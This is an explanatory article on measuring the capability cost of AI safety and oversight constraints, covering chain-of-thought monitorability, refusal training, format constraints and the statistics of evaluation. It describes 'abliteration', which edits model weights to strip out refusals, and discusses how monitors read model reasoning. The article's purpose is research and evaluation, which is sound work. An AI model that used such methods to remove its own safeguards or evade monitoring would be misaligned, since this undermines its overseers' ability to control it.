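# Measuring what oversight and safety constraints cost AI systems in capability

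## What counts as a capability cost

A capability cost is the performance, computing power, useful answers or time that an AI system loses because of an oversight or safety constraint, compared with the same system without it. Developers impose these constraints so that people can read what a system is doing, check it, contain it or stop it. Much of the literature calls the loss an "alignment tax" or a "safety tax". Its size matters because competing developers have a reason to leave out a safeguard that makes a model noticeably slower or weaker.

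### Reasoning models and the constraints on them

Most of the systems discussed here are reasoning models, language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers build them in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, and acquires most of its general knowledge. In fine-tuning, developers train it on a much smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts many problems, a scoring rule rates each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For mathematics and code, the scorer can be a short program that checks the final answer or runs the tests. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a verifiable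 reward and credits DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, with showing how well it works.

Given a prompt, a trained model first writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then gives an answer or takes an action such as running a command. Each token takes computing power, so long reasoning uses a lot of it. Reinforcement learning shapes the chain of thought to help produce a high-scoring answer, not to inform a reader. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that nothing in ordinary training requires the chain of thought to keep details that matter only to someone monitoring it.

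Several of the constraints are meant to correct for that. A language consistency reward is an extra training score for keeping the chain of thought in one target language, so that an overseer who reads only English, for example, can follow all of it. The aim of keeping reasoning readable also affects which architecture developers choose and what they avoid doing. Some experimental architectures reason in internal numerical states instead of text. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers, all else equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice". Readable reasoning gives the overseer a chance to see a plan before the model carries it out. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites the hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI platform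 Hugging Face. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would likely have caught the activity had it been running.

Output filters block dangerous answers before the user sees them, and training-data filters remove documents before the model can learn from them. Sandboxes and tool limits restrict an agent's actions. An agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, can run code but cannot reach the open internet or a company's live systems, so an overseer can contain its mistakes. Monitors, which are often AI models themselves, read outputs, actions or chains of thought and raise an alarm or halt the run. Developers increasingly combine these measures. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes "defence-in-depth", with safeguards layered across training, deployment and later monitoring, so the capability cost to a user often comes from several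 constraints together.

### The definition

Let Φ be a system's score on a stated evaluation, where higher is better. Then

capability cost = Φ(unconstrained) − Φ(constrained)

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the alignment tax as the model's score before safety training minus its score afterward. For quantities where lower is better, such as tokens or seconds, the subtraction is reversed.

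The definition of a capability cost includes the words "on a stated evaluation" because the same training can produce a gain on one evaluation and a loss on another. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 with human feedback to make InstructGPT. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, human raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of the same size about 85 per cent of the time. But it scored lower than GPT-3 on DROP and SQuAD, two tests of reading comprehension, and on translation from French.

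A capability cost can be negative, meaning that the constraint improves performance. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic placed fourteen sample conversations, totalling about 4,600 words, before each task. The conversations showed an assistant that was always polite, helpful and accurate. On two Python coding tests, the smaller models scored markedly worse with this prompt, apparently because it confused them, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored better. The paper reports these results under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". On Lambada, a test of predicting a passage's last word, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every model size, though changes in the test's formatting moved scores by much more.

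*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rules out negative values by defining the tax on reasoning as the drop in expected reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score rises. This suits a method meant to do no harm to reasoning, but it is a poor choice for averaging over many tests, because random error raises some scores and lowers others, and only the rises are set to zero. A constraint with no effect would then show a positive average cost, a bias that the signed difference avoids.

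### Four forms of cost

Researchers most often report capability costs as lower performance at equal computing power. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. One set of training examples, SafeChain, contained long chains of thought, and the other, DirectRefusal, contained a short fixed thought and an immediate refusal. They measured accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME24 and MATH500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA), and the share of 1,000 harmful test prompts that drew a harmful answer.

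| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model (s1.1-32B) | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| After SafeChain | 56.31 | 30.8 |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.49 | 0.8 |

The capability cost is 7.09 points with SafeChain and 30.91 with DirectRefusal, which left the model weaker than it had been before it learned to reason. The last column matters as much as the one before it, since a capability cost means little without knowing how much safety improved. For another model, LIMO32B, SafeChain training lowered the GPQA score by 8 points, and the share of harmful answers did not fall (29.5 per cent before, 30.5 after).

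A constraint can also increase the computing power a model uses without lowering its accuracy. Anwar and colleagues first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, to reason in fewer tokens, which made its chains of thought less complete and less legible. They then trained it to make the chain of thought more informative about the output. On GPQA, this second round recovered 56.3 per cent of the lost monitorability and kept 80.2 per cent of the token savings. On AIME, it recovered less monitorability and kept 72.5 per cent of the savings. Accuracy held or rose on AIME and on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, so a table of benchmark scores alone would not have shown the extra token use.

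Developers can often trade lost accuracy for extra computation by letting a constrained model think longer until its accuracy returns. That extra computation is the compute-equivalent cost. It helps to know whether a constraint requires extra computation once or with every use. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation), under 2 per cent of the 3,640 for GPT-3, and OpenAI had to do it only once. A chain of thought that is a fifth longer uses a fifth more reasoning tokens on every request for as long as the model is in service.

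Over-refusal, which means blocking or refusing a harmless request, is easy to miss. A constraint may leave a model's score on a mathematics test unchanged but make it turn away a nurse who asks about the maximum safe dose of a drug. The test doesn't detect this because it contains no questions that look dangerous. Sun and colleagues therefore measured over-refusal separately from reasoning in the *SAVeR²* experiments.

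The remaining form of capability cost is lost time. Users wait while a guard model checks an answer, and Sun and colleagues note in their work on continual learning that external guards always add delay and complexity. Developers also lose time when they build safeguards or hold back a release or a training run until the safeguards are ready. Benchmarks don't measure these development delays, and few researchers have tried to.

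### Intended and collateral loss

Some capability loss is intended. If a developer filters weapons research out of the training data and the model then does badly on questions about weapons, the filter has worked. If the model also does worse at ordinary chemistry, that loss is a side effect. An evaluation that mixes the two kinds of question will overstate the capability cost, so evaluators need to score the benign questions separately.

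Safety measures can reduce capability in unexpected areas. Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier work in which efforts to make language models less toxic also made them worse at modelling text from under-represented groups, because the training data associated those groups' language with toxicity. A model may also fail to give a harmful answer because it has become less capable. Huang and colleagues asked s1.1-32B for a Spanish swear word, and it reasoned to the correct answer. After SafeChain training, the model still did not refuse, but it got the word wrong, possibly because its reasoning had deteriorated. This is a single example, but a careless scorer could easily have counted the wrong answer as an improvement in safety.

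One mechanism behind collateral loss is fairly well understood. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, and the same parameters serve many skills. Let g_s be the gradient of the safety objective, which records how a small change in each parameter would alter the safety error, let g_r be the same for reasoning, and let η be the size of the step. In the derivation behind *SAVeR²*, the reasoning performance that the safety part of one step takes away is approximately

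−η⟨g_s, g_r⟩

where the angle brackets denote the inner product, a measure of how far the two gradients agree. If they agree, the product is positive and the safety step helps reasoning as well. If they conflict, the step does damage, and the method removes the conflicting part of g_s before it updates the model. This only protects reasoning to a first approximation, and only the reasoning that the chosen examples represent. Conflicting gradients are also not the whole story: Sun and colleagues, who use a related correction, list poorly chosen data, badly calibrated refusals and the sensitivity of benchmarks among the other possible causes.

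The capability cost of a constraint also depends on whether we measure the model or the whole product. An output filter doesn't change the model, so testing the model alone will show no cost, even though users of the product get blocked answers and delays. A sandbox doesn't reduce an agent's programming skill, but it may stop the agent from finishing a job that requires a download. Refusal training tends to cause the opposite error, where test scores make the loss of ability look larger than it is. A model that declines to answer may still have the underlying knowledge, in which case a lower score reflects a change in willingness more than in ability.

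### History of the term "alignment tax"

The idea of an alignment tax predates measurements of it. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* lists a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky whose title states that aligning an artificial general intelligence adds significant development time. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the term in a talk he posted as *AI alignment landscape* (paulfchristiano, 2019). In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah described the tax as "extra technical cost for safety" and noted that Christiano applied it to alignment, meaning whether a system is trying to do what people want, and not to competence. Christiano distinguished getting developers to bear the tax, through persuasion or coordination, from reducing it through technical work.

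This early use of "alignment tax" was part of an argument about future systems. In the Alignment Forum's entry on the term, markovial and Dakara include developer time, extra computing power and lower performance in the tax. They write that with no tax there is no reason to deploy an unaligned system, while with the maximum tax an aligned system is useless, which leaves a choice between deploying an unaligned system and deploying none.

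Askell and colleagues measured the alignment tax by running the same tests with and without their prompt. Ouyang and colleagues applied the term to the drop in benchmark scores during InstructGPT's RL training. Mixing updates on ordinary pretraining text into the RL reduced the losses on every affected dataset, and the model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. They also explained why the size of the tax matters: "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption." By then the term had narrowed from any burden alignment might place on a developer to points lost on public tests.

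"Safety tax" had long been used loosely, but Huang and colleagues used it specifically for the reasoning accuracy that a reasoning model loses when developers train it to refuse harmful requests. This loss is simple to measure, because anyone who has the model from before the safety training can run the same tests on both versions.

Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, use "monitorability tax" for the overall cost to a developer of keeping a model's chain of thought monitorable, which they weigh against the benefit to society. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats monitorability as whether a monitor can use that text to determine if a model is taking dangerous actions. The policy paper's comparison is with a model that reasons in internal states instead of text. This makes the definition hard to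 apply, because there may be no existing system on which to measure Φ(unconstrained). According to Davies and Bearman, nobody has confirmed that a frontier model works this way, although press reports in 2026 suggested that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a "looped" design that does more of its reasoning without text. A companion post by one of the policy paper's co-authors, *on keeping chains of thought monitorable*, reports an informal poll of technical AI safety people. The median guess was that reasoning without text would be ten times as efficient by the time of artificial general intelligence, but the answers varied enormously. Comparisons between existing models, such as those OpenAI has published, have better evidence behind them but address a narrower question.

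## Experimental designs for estimating the cost

A researcher measuring a capability cost usually has only one of the two systems that the definition compares and must build or find the other. The choice of second system determines what the estimate measures. Researchers use five designs: they train a model both with and without the constraint, test one model before and after safety training, impose the constraint only while the model runs, compare different systems of equal capability, or switch a safeguard on and off for real users.

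### Training the same model twice

The cleanest design is to train two copies of a model from the same starting weights, one with the constraint and one without, while keeping the other data, the learning rate and the number of steps the same. The difference in score is the effect of adding the constraint to that training recipe, at that model size and run length. Repeating a run with one component left out is called an ablation. DeepSeek's test of a language consistency reward, covered in a later section, is an example.

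If two copies of a model are trained on the same data, except that one gets no safety examples, that copy also gets less training. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) avoided this by replacing the safety examples with ordinary instructions. They fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba that had only been pretrained, on the same 60,000 multilingual instruction examples. One copy also got 20,000 English safety examples, and the other got 20,000 more ordinary instructions. However, the ordinary instructions covered six languages evenly, so the copy without safety training had more practice in Arabic and Thai. This would make safety training appear to reduce capability more in those languages.

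Two training runs that differ only in their random seed also end with different scores, a problem the next section covers. The main practical limit is price, because a developer must pay to train a frontier model twice to get this estimate. Yoon and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter copies for about 150 steps.

### Testing a model before and after safety training

Running the same tests on a model before and after its safety training is much cheaper than training it twice, but this holds only the starting weights and the tests fixed. The safety-trained model has also had more training, on a narrow set of examples with their own length and style. Let θ₀ be the model before safety training and θₛ the model after it. Let θ_c be a control, which starts from θ₀ and trains for just as long on harmless questions with answers in the same style. Then

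Φ(θ₀) − Φ(θₛ) = [Φ(θ₀) − Φ(θ_c)] + [Φ(θ_c) − Φ(θₛ)]

A before-and-after test measures the total capability loss, which includes both the damage from further narrow training of any kind and the damage from learning to refuse. Without a control for the first part, a researcher will usually overstate how much of the loss comes from learning to refuse.

Huang and colleagues used this design without such a control. They tested three models, s1.1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B, which all began as the same general-purpose Qwen model and differ in the data used to train them to reason. They updated all the parameters by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. For s1.1-32B, five passes over 1,000 examples took 10 to 15 minutes on eight H200 chips. The table gives accuracy on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, with the share of harmful answers in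 brackets.

| Model | Before (%) | After SafeChain (%) | After DirectRefusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.59 (60.4) | 51.52 (30.8) | 35.35 (0.8) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.56 (50.7) | 54.55 (42.1) | 40.40 (6.3) |
| LIMO-32B | 49.49 (29.5) | 41.41 (30.5) | 34.85 (1.2) |

Training on DirectRefusal lowered mathematics scores much more than training on SafeChain. With DirectRefusal, s1.1-32B fell from 91.6 to 48.8 per cent on MATH500 and from 40.0 to 13.3 per cent on AIME24. With SafeChain, it fell to 87.4 and 30.0 per cent. AIME24 has only 30 questions, so SafeChain's ten-point loss there amounts to three questions. These results contradict the SafeChain paper, which had reported that training on the dataset could improve reasoning on some tests.

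After training on SafeChain, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answered only about two fewer of 198 questions correctly. A related DeepSeek model had generated the SafeChain examples, and Huang and colleagues suggested that training on text similar to a model's own output does less damage. But harmful answers also fell less than they did for s1.1-32B, so the loss may have been small because the model learned little from the examples.

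The missing control matters most for DirectRefusal. Five training passes over 1,000 copies of its fixed thought, "I should not answer this question!", could teach a model to stop thinking early on any question, which alone would severely damage its performance in mathematics. A control run on harmless questions with equally short thoughts would have shown how much of the loss came from shorter thinking. Huang and colleagues also note that they used no reinforcement learning, so the result may not apply to developers who use it for safety training.

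A later study used the same model and training data but estimated a much smaller loss on MATH500. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal again, with the same learning rate and number of passes. The GPQA score afterward was 35.4 per cent, matching the earlier study, but the MATH500 score was 74.4 per cent instead of 48.8, so the estimated loss was 18 points instead of 43. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for thinking and answer together and had another model grade the answers, which may account for some of the gap. The difference of about 25 points between the two estimates is larger than most of the losses reported in this literature.

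### Safety costs in different languages

Developers seldom release a model's weights from just before its safety training, so Yoon and colleagues approximated them by removing refusals from finished models, a procedure nicknamed "abliteration". It compares a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, finds the direction that best separates the two, and edits the weights so that their outputs have no component along that direction. This involves no further training, so no new data can confound the comparison between the original and edited models.

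They wanted to know whether safety training costs users of some languages more than others. Comparing a safety-trained model's scores in Thai and English would not answer this, because the model may simply be worse at Thai. Yoon and colleagues instead compared two answers to the same Thai prompt, one from the safety-trained model and one from its abliterated copy. Weak Thai drags both answers down, so it largely cancels out. For each language L they defined

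Cost(L) = P(a judge prefers the abliterated model's answer)

and subtracted Cost(English) to get the extra cost of using language L. The judge was GPT-5-mini, which read each pair twice with the order swapped. Three native speakers checked about 100 verdicts each in English, Korean and Chinese, and when both sides picked a winner they agreed with the judge 88 to 93 per cent of the time.

Yoon and colleagues took 100 prompts from each of three over-refusal tests and translated them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. The prompts look dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The table shows the average extra cost in those five languages, in percentage points. Judges tend to prefer longer answers, so one column uses only pairs of answers with similar lengths. Another column repeats the comparison on ordinary instructions that should not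 trigger safety behaviour, for the two models with a clear gap.

| Model | Prompts that look dangerous | Answers of similar length | Ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | +19.3 | +13.3 | +6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +10.9 | +8.0 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.6 | −0.4 | |
| Qwen3-32B | −10.3 | −5.9 | |

According to the paper's abstract, the cost is "consistently" higher for non-English users, but this is clearly true of only two of the four model families. For Qwen3, the cost was higher for English speakers. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to safety training that often fails to take effect in other languages, in which case the lower cost comes with less protection.

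The extra cost of safety training in languages other than English is better evidence than the cost in any single language. The judge preferred the abliterated Gemma's answer only about 17 per cent of the time in English and about 37 per cent in the other languages. Both figures are below 50, so on average the judge preferred the safety-trained model. Safety training may have made Gemma more helpful on harmless questions, or abliteration may have damaged the copy. On a set of harmless multilingual tasks, the abliterated Gemma scored 2.5 points below the original in English and 4.8 below in Chinese. Such damage makes the cost of safety training look too small. Comparing languages removes this error if the damage is similar in each, as it was for most of the models and languages.

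As a further check, Yoon and colleagues applied the same judging to the two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base that they had trained, neither of which needed abliteration. The judge preferred the copy without safety training in 57.9 per cent of English comparisons and 41.6 per cent of non-English comparisons. For the abliterated Qwen3-32B, the figures were 57.4 and 47.9 per cent. This agreement provides some reassurance about abliteration, but little evidence about the large gaps for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, because the gap runs the other way in the Qwen3 family.

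### Whether the cost belongs to the goal or the method

A before-and-after test measures how much capability a model loses when it is made safer in one particular way, but another way might reach the same level of safety with a smaller loss. Xie and colleagues tested this by keeping the questions and refusals in the DirectRefusal training data and changing only the wording. They had s1.1-7B restate each thought and answer in its own words, then trained it on the restated version. Its average accuracy on four reasoning tests fell from 57.8 per cent to 18.5 after training on the original wording, and to 48.7 after training on the restated version. The share of safe answers rose from 38.3 per cent to 99.5 and 96.3 respectively. So about three-quarters of the lost accuracy came from the wording, although the model trained on the restated version was also slightly less safe.

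Gradient projection changes the training step instead of the data. Sun and colleagues, in their work on safety training as continual learning, computed gradients on small sets of examples of helpful and truthful answers. These gradients show which directions in the model's parameters matter for those abilities. Let the columns of U be perpendicular unit vectors that span these directions, and let g be the gradient of the safety objective. The method then trains with

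g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg)

which is the part of g perpendicular to all of them. The *SAVeR²* method described earlier removes a component only when safety and reasoning pull against each other. This one removes the shared component in either case, so it also gives up any improvement that safety training would have brought along those directions. Because the important directions shift as the model learns, the method estimates them again every few steps.

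Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples, first by imitation and then by direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers.

| Test | Before (%) | Ordinary safety training (%) | With projection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.33 | 51.94 | 63.96 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.33 | 0.53 | 3.03 |
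| AdvGLUE (deliberately misleading text) | 77.55 | 66.92 | 72.35 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 73.50 | 72.14 | 70.64 |
| StrongReject (resisting harmful requests) | 44.83 | 95.53 | 97.14 |

Projection reduced the drop in instruction following from 12.4 points to 0.4, while safety on StrongReject rose slightly. Almost all of that drop therefore came from the training method. But the drop on MMLU grew from 1.4 points to 2.9. Computing the extra gradients also lengthened training in the imitation stage from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. The paper's headline figure, an "average gain" of 42.74 per cent against 33.98, combines safety and capability scores, so it could rise even if capability fell.

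*SAVeR²*, by Sun and colleagues, a separate team, claims that projection "effectively" eliminates the safety tax, which needs similar care. Their 7-billion-parameter model lost only 0.7 points on average over five tests, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8 to 33.7. A version trained without projection scored 32.5, so projection recovered little of the loss. The method also raised the refusal rate for harmless prompts on three tests from 4.7 to 22.3 per cent, even after extra training against over-refusal.

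A simpler option is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and learns a small correction, so that W′ = W + (α/r)BA. Here B and A are thin matrices, r is the number of independent directions in which the weights can change, and α sets the size of the correction. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) used DirectRefusal to train three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. With r = 1, the models became about as safe as they did under full fine-tuning and kept most of their reasoning ability. In Sun and colleagues' gradient-projection experiments, however, LoRA reduced the IFEval score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 29.4. The two findings may be compatible. Xue and Mirzasoleiman theorize that LoRA protects abilities that depend on many independent directions in the weights. They think reasoning is such an ability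 and instruction following is not, and in their experiments LoRA stopped helping when they applied it to an instruction-following model.

For a required level of safety s, the cost of the goal is the lowest cost of any method that reaches it:

C*(s) = min C(m), over all methods m with safety of at least s

Each experiment measures C(m) for one method, so apart from noise it gives an upper bound on C*(s). Common methods cause a loss and better ones cause less, but nobody has shown where the minimum lies. The evidence therefore does not establish that a loss is unavoidable, as Wang and colleagues imply when they define the safety tax as a loss that fine-tuning on safety data "will inevitably" cause. The lowest figure in a long list of methods is also likely to be too low, because the method that ranks first does so partly through luck on the tests.

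### Imposing the constraint only at inference

Researchers can also leave the weights alone and impose the constraint while the model generates text. They may ask for it in the prompt, or enforce it by constrained decoding, which blocks forbidden tokens at each step and shares their probability among the rest:

p′(xₜ) ∝ p(xₜ) × 1[xₜ is allowed]

where p(xₜ) is the model's probability for the next token and the bracket equals one for an allowed token and zero otherwise. The same model answers the same questions both ways, so the design is cheap and removes all differences in training. It identifies the cost of imposing a constraint on a model that has not adapted to it.

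Much of the careful work with this design concerns output formats such as JSON, structured text that programs can read. The methods apply equally to an actual oversight constraint, such as the rule "reason only in English". *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it through constrained decoding. Across six open models, three reasoning tests and four formats, asking accounted for an average loss of 3.9 points and enforcement for 1.6. Most of the loss would therefore remain even with a perfect decoder. Letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer in a second step recovered most of the loss.

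Asking for a format also makes the prompt longer and more demanding, which could lower scores by itself. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, controlled for this with a prompt that asked for the same content as the JSON prompt but in ordinary prose. On 100 hard mathematics problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7 per cent with a simple prompt, 80.7 with the detailed prose prompt and 52.5 with JSON. The extra demands therefore lowered the score by 8 points and the format by another 28. Much of Haiku's loss came from answers that were cut off by the token limit. GPT-4o-mini also lost 28 points, but its loss persisted when Fan quadrupled the limit and no answers were cut off.

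Lee and colleagues also tested Haiku 4.5, and its score on their mathematics problems rose slightly with JSON. Fan used only the hardest level of problem and a long template that required separate fields for the approach, each step and its verification. Requiring JSON could thus lower this one model's score by 36 points or not at all, depending on the template, the problems and the token limit.

Restricting a model to one language can have opposite effects on different tests. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that constrained decoding into Chinese alone lowered an open reasoning model's MATH500 score by 5.6 points but raised its score on fill-in questions from China's university entrance exam.

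### Comparing systems of equal capability

Instead of holding the weights fixed, a researcher can hold a test score fixed. Suppose a small model that thinks at length and a large model that thinks briefly both answer 80 per cent of a mathematics test, and a monitor finds the small model's reasoning easier to follow. If C(m, a) is the computing power that system m needs to reach accuracy a, the cost of choosing the more readable system is

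C(small, 80%) − C(large, 80%)

Comparing two existing systems helps a developer decide which to deploy, and it needs no new training. It doesn't show what caused the difference in readability, because the models may also differ in age, training data and size, any of which could affect it. OpenAI's comparisons, covered in the section on readable reasoning, are of this type.

Two systems can also score equally on one test but differ in how much ability they have beyond what it requires. In Fan's experiment, Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.7 and 89.3 per cent without JSON. With JSON, Haiku's score fell by 36.2 points and Sonnet's by 0.6. Sonnet with JSON and Haiku without it both scored 88.7, so a researcher who compared those two would have concluded that JSON did not reduce capability. Matching systems on several tests, including harder ones, makes this mistake less likely.

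Researchers can also compare the capability of models at similar levels of safety. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did this by saving their models after every pass over the training data and plotting safety against reasoning for each saved version. When each method has only one safety score and one reasoning score, a method that does less to make the model safe seems to preserve reasoning better, as SafeChain does next to DirectRefusal.

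### Switching a safeguard on and off in live traffic

A company with a product in use can switch a safeguard off for a random share of requests. The model, the period and the mix of requests are then the same on both sides, apart from chance. The difference identifies the safeguard's effect on the product as people actually use it, including blocked requests, waiting time, unfinished tasks and users who give up. No benchmark reproduces that mix. For over-refusal, the quantity of interest is

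P(blocked | harmless, safeguard on) − P(blocked | harmless, safeguard off)

Reviewers have to decide which requests were harmless, and the requests that a filter blocks by mistake are often the hardest to judge. If reviewers also wrongly judge these requests to be harmful, they will record too few mistakes.

The largest bias comes from the requests a company leaves out of the experiment. It cannot responsibly turn off a weapons filter for people asking about weapons, so it is likely to run the experiment on traffic where the filter rarely acts, and the estimate will be too low. Refusals also change how users behave. A chemist who has met several may rephrase her questions or go elsewhere, and the requests she no longer sends appear in neither group.

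Some companies may prefer to run a new filter without letting it block anything, and record what it would have blocked. They can then count false alarms before launch, but they can't measure the delay users would notice or see what users would do after a refusal. Comparing the weeks before and after a launch gives even weaker evidence, since the model, the users and the attackers may all have changed. The production refusal figures in the later section on filters cover only part of the loss in capability.

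### Confounds and the direction of their bias

If an unconstrained model has had more tuning than the constrained one, the measured capability loss will be too high. This can easily happen when a team spends months choosing settings for its normal training and then adds a constraint without retuning them. Papers that propose a remedy can have the opposite problem, because researchers have more reason to tune their own remedy than its rivals. Xie and colleagues compared their restated examples with the original ones under a compressed form of LoRA. With the original examples, average reasoning accuracy was 58.0 per cent, no worse than before training, but the safety score also stayed at 38.3. Because the training did not improve safety, the unchanged accuracy does not show that safety can be improved without losing capability. Xue and Mirzasoleiman got LoRA to work with the same kind of data,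 which suggests that the settings were at fault.

If the test setup lowers the unconstrained model's score, the experiment will underestimate the cost of a safety constraint, because the model has already lost points that the constraint could have removed. In tests by Xie and colleagues, s1.1-7B scored only 28.7 per cent on MMLU-Pro before any safety training, half the 57.4 per cent scored by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a comparable model without reasoning training. The likely reason is the 5,000-token limit, which would cut off long chains of thought.

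Inference-only experiments usually overestimate the capability loss from a constraint because the model has never practised under it. Lee and colleagues found that format requests caused little or no loss in three recent closed models, while older and open models still lost accuracy. They conclude that the loss is not inherent in structured output, although they could not see how the newer models had learned to avoid it. The loss that remains after training with a constraint is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to adopt it permanently.

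Benchmarks that leave out the affected tasks underestimate the loss of capability. On grade-school mathematics, Fan found no significant loss from JSON for any model, including those that lost about 30 points on hard problems. Even Claude Opus 4.7, a frontier model, lost 5.3 points on competition problems from AIME. Evaluations of safety training often leave out tests of over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless prompts. Before safety training, s1.1-7B answered all of the harmless prompts in XSTest, one such test. After training on 1,000 DirectRefusal examples, it answered 49.8 per cent. Sun and colleagues applied *SAVeR²* to the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, but the only capability score in their main results is MMLU, which fell from 86.6 to 85.3. That score is weak evidence about the model's ability in mathematics or programming.

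Experiments on small models often overestimate the capability loss in large ones. On the three tests that Xie and colleagues gave to both models, DirectRefusal lowered the average score of s1.1-7B by 46.6 points and that of s1.1-32B by 26.3. In early experiments by Askell and colleagues, prompting also made small models worse at coding and large ones better. But the loss does not always shrink as models grow. With *SAVeR²*, average capability rose by 1.4 points at 1.5 billion parameters, fell by 0.7 at 7 billion and rose by 0.5 at 14 billion. Experiments on small models can also miss a loss in large ones if it affects an ability that the small models lack.

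Short training runs can bias the estimate in either direction. When Xie and colleagues increased the number of original DirectRefusal examples from 100, accuracy fell from 56.6 to 16.4 per cent, so a short run would have missed most of the damage. The theory behind *SAVeR²* points the same way. The loss that its projection fails to remove has the bound

T ≤ (L/2) Σₜ ηₜ²‖dₜ‖²

where L limits how sharply reasoning performance can curve as the parameters change, ηₜ is the size of step t and dₜ its direction. Every further step adds to the sum, so the guarantee weakens as training continues. On the other hand, a model that trains under a constraint may do badly at first and recover as it learns to work within it, in which case a short run overstates the lasting cost. Measuring the cost at several points during training would show which of these is happening, and whether the gap was still changing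 when the run ended.

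## Statistical noise and common units

Many reported capability losses are only a few points, and a model's score can vary that much even when the model hasn't changed. A researcher who reports a loss has to show that it is larger than chance would produce. Showing that a constraint is harmless usually takes more data, because the researcher has to rule out a loss large enough to matter. Comparing losses on different tests also requires a common unit.

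### Question noise, sampling noise and training noise

Question noise arises because a benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have asked, and another equally good selection would have been slightly easier or harder. Sampling noise arises because the model picks tokens partly at random, so it may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Training noise arises from the random seed used in a training run, which affects details such as the order of the data. Repeating the run with a different seed produces a model with a different score.

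Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the first two. Suppose models A and B each answer the same n questions K times. Let ω² be the variance, from question to question, of the true gap between their chances of success, and let σ_A² and σ_B² be the average variance of a single answer from each model. If the researcher trained both models, the formula needs a further term for the variance τ² between training runs:

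Var(measured loss) = ω²/n + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/(nK) + 2τ²

Sampling more answers per question (a larger K) reduces only the middle term. Adding questions reduces the first two, and only repeated training reduces the last. In Miller's example of a 198-question test, the size of GPQA, taking ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited answers would lower it only to about 6.6.

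Repeated sampling helps most when the two models are closely related, as they are in most studies of capability costs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that sampling noise was usually larger than question noise. For two models trained from the same checkpoint and tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, question noise was about a sixth as large as sampling noise. Some researchers remove sampling noise by making the model always choose its most probable token. Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour under test and can convert sampling noise into question noise, which collecting more answers to each question cannot reduce.

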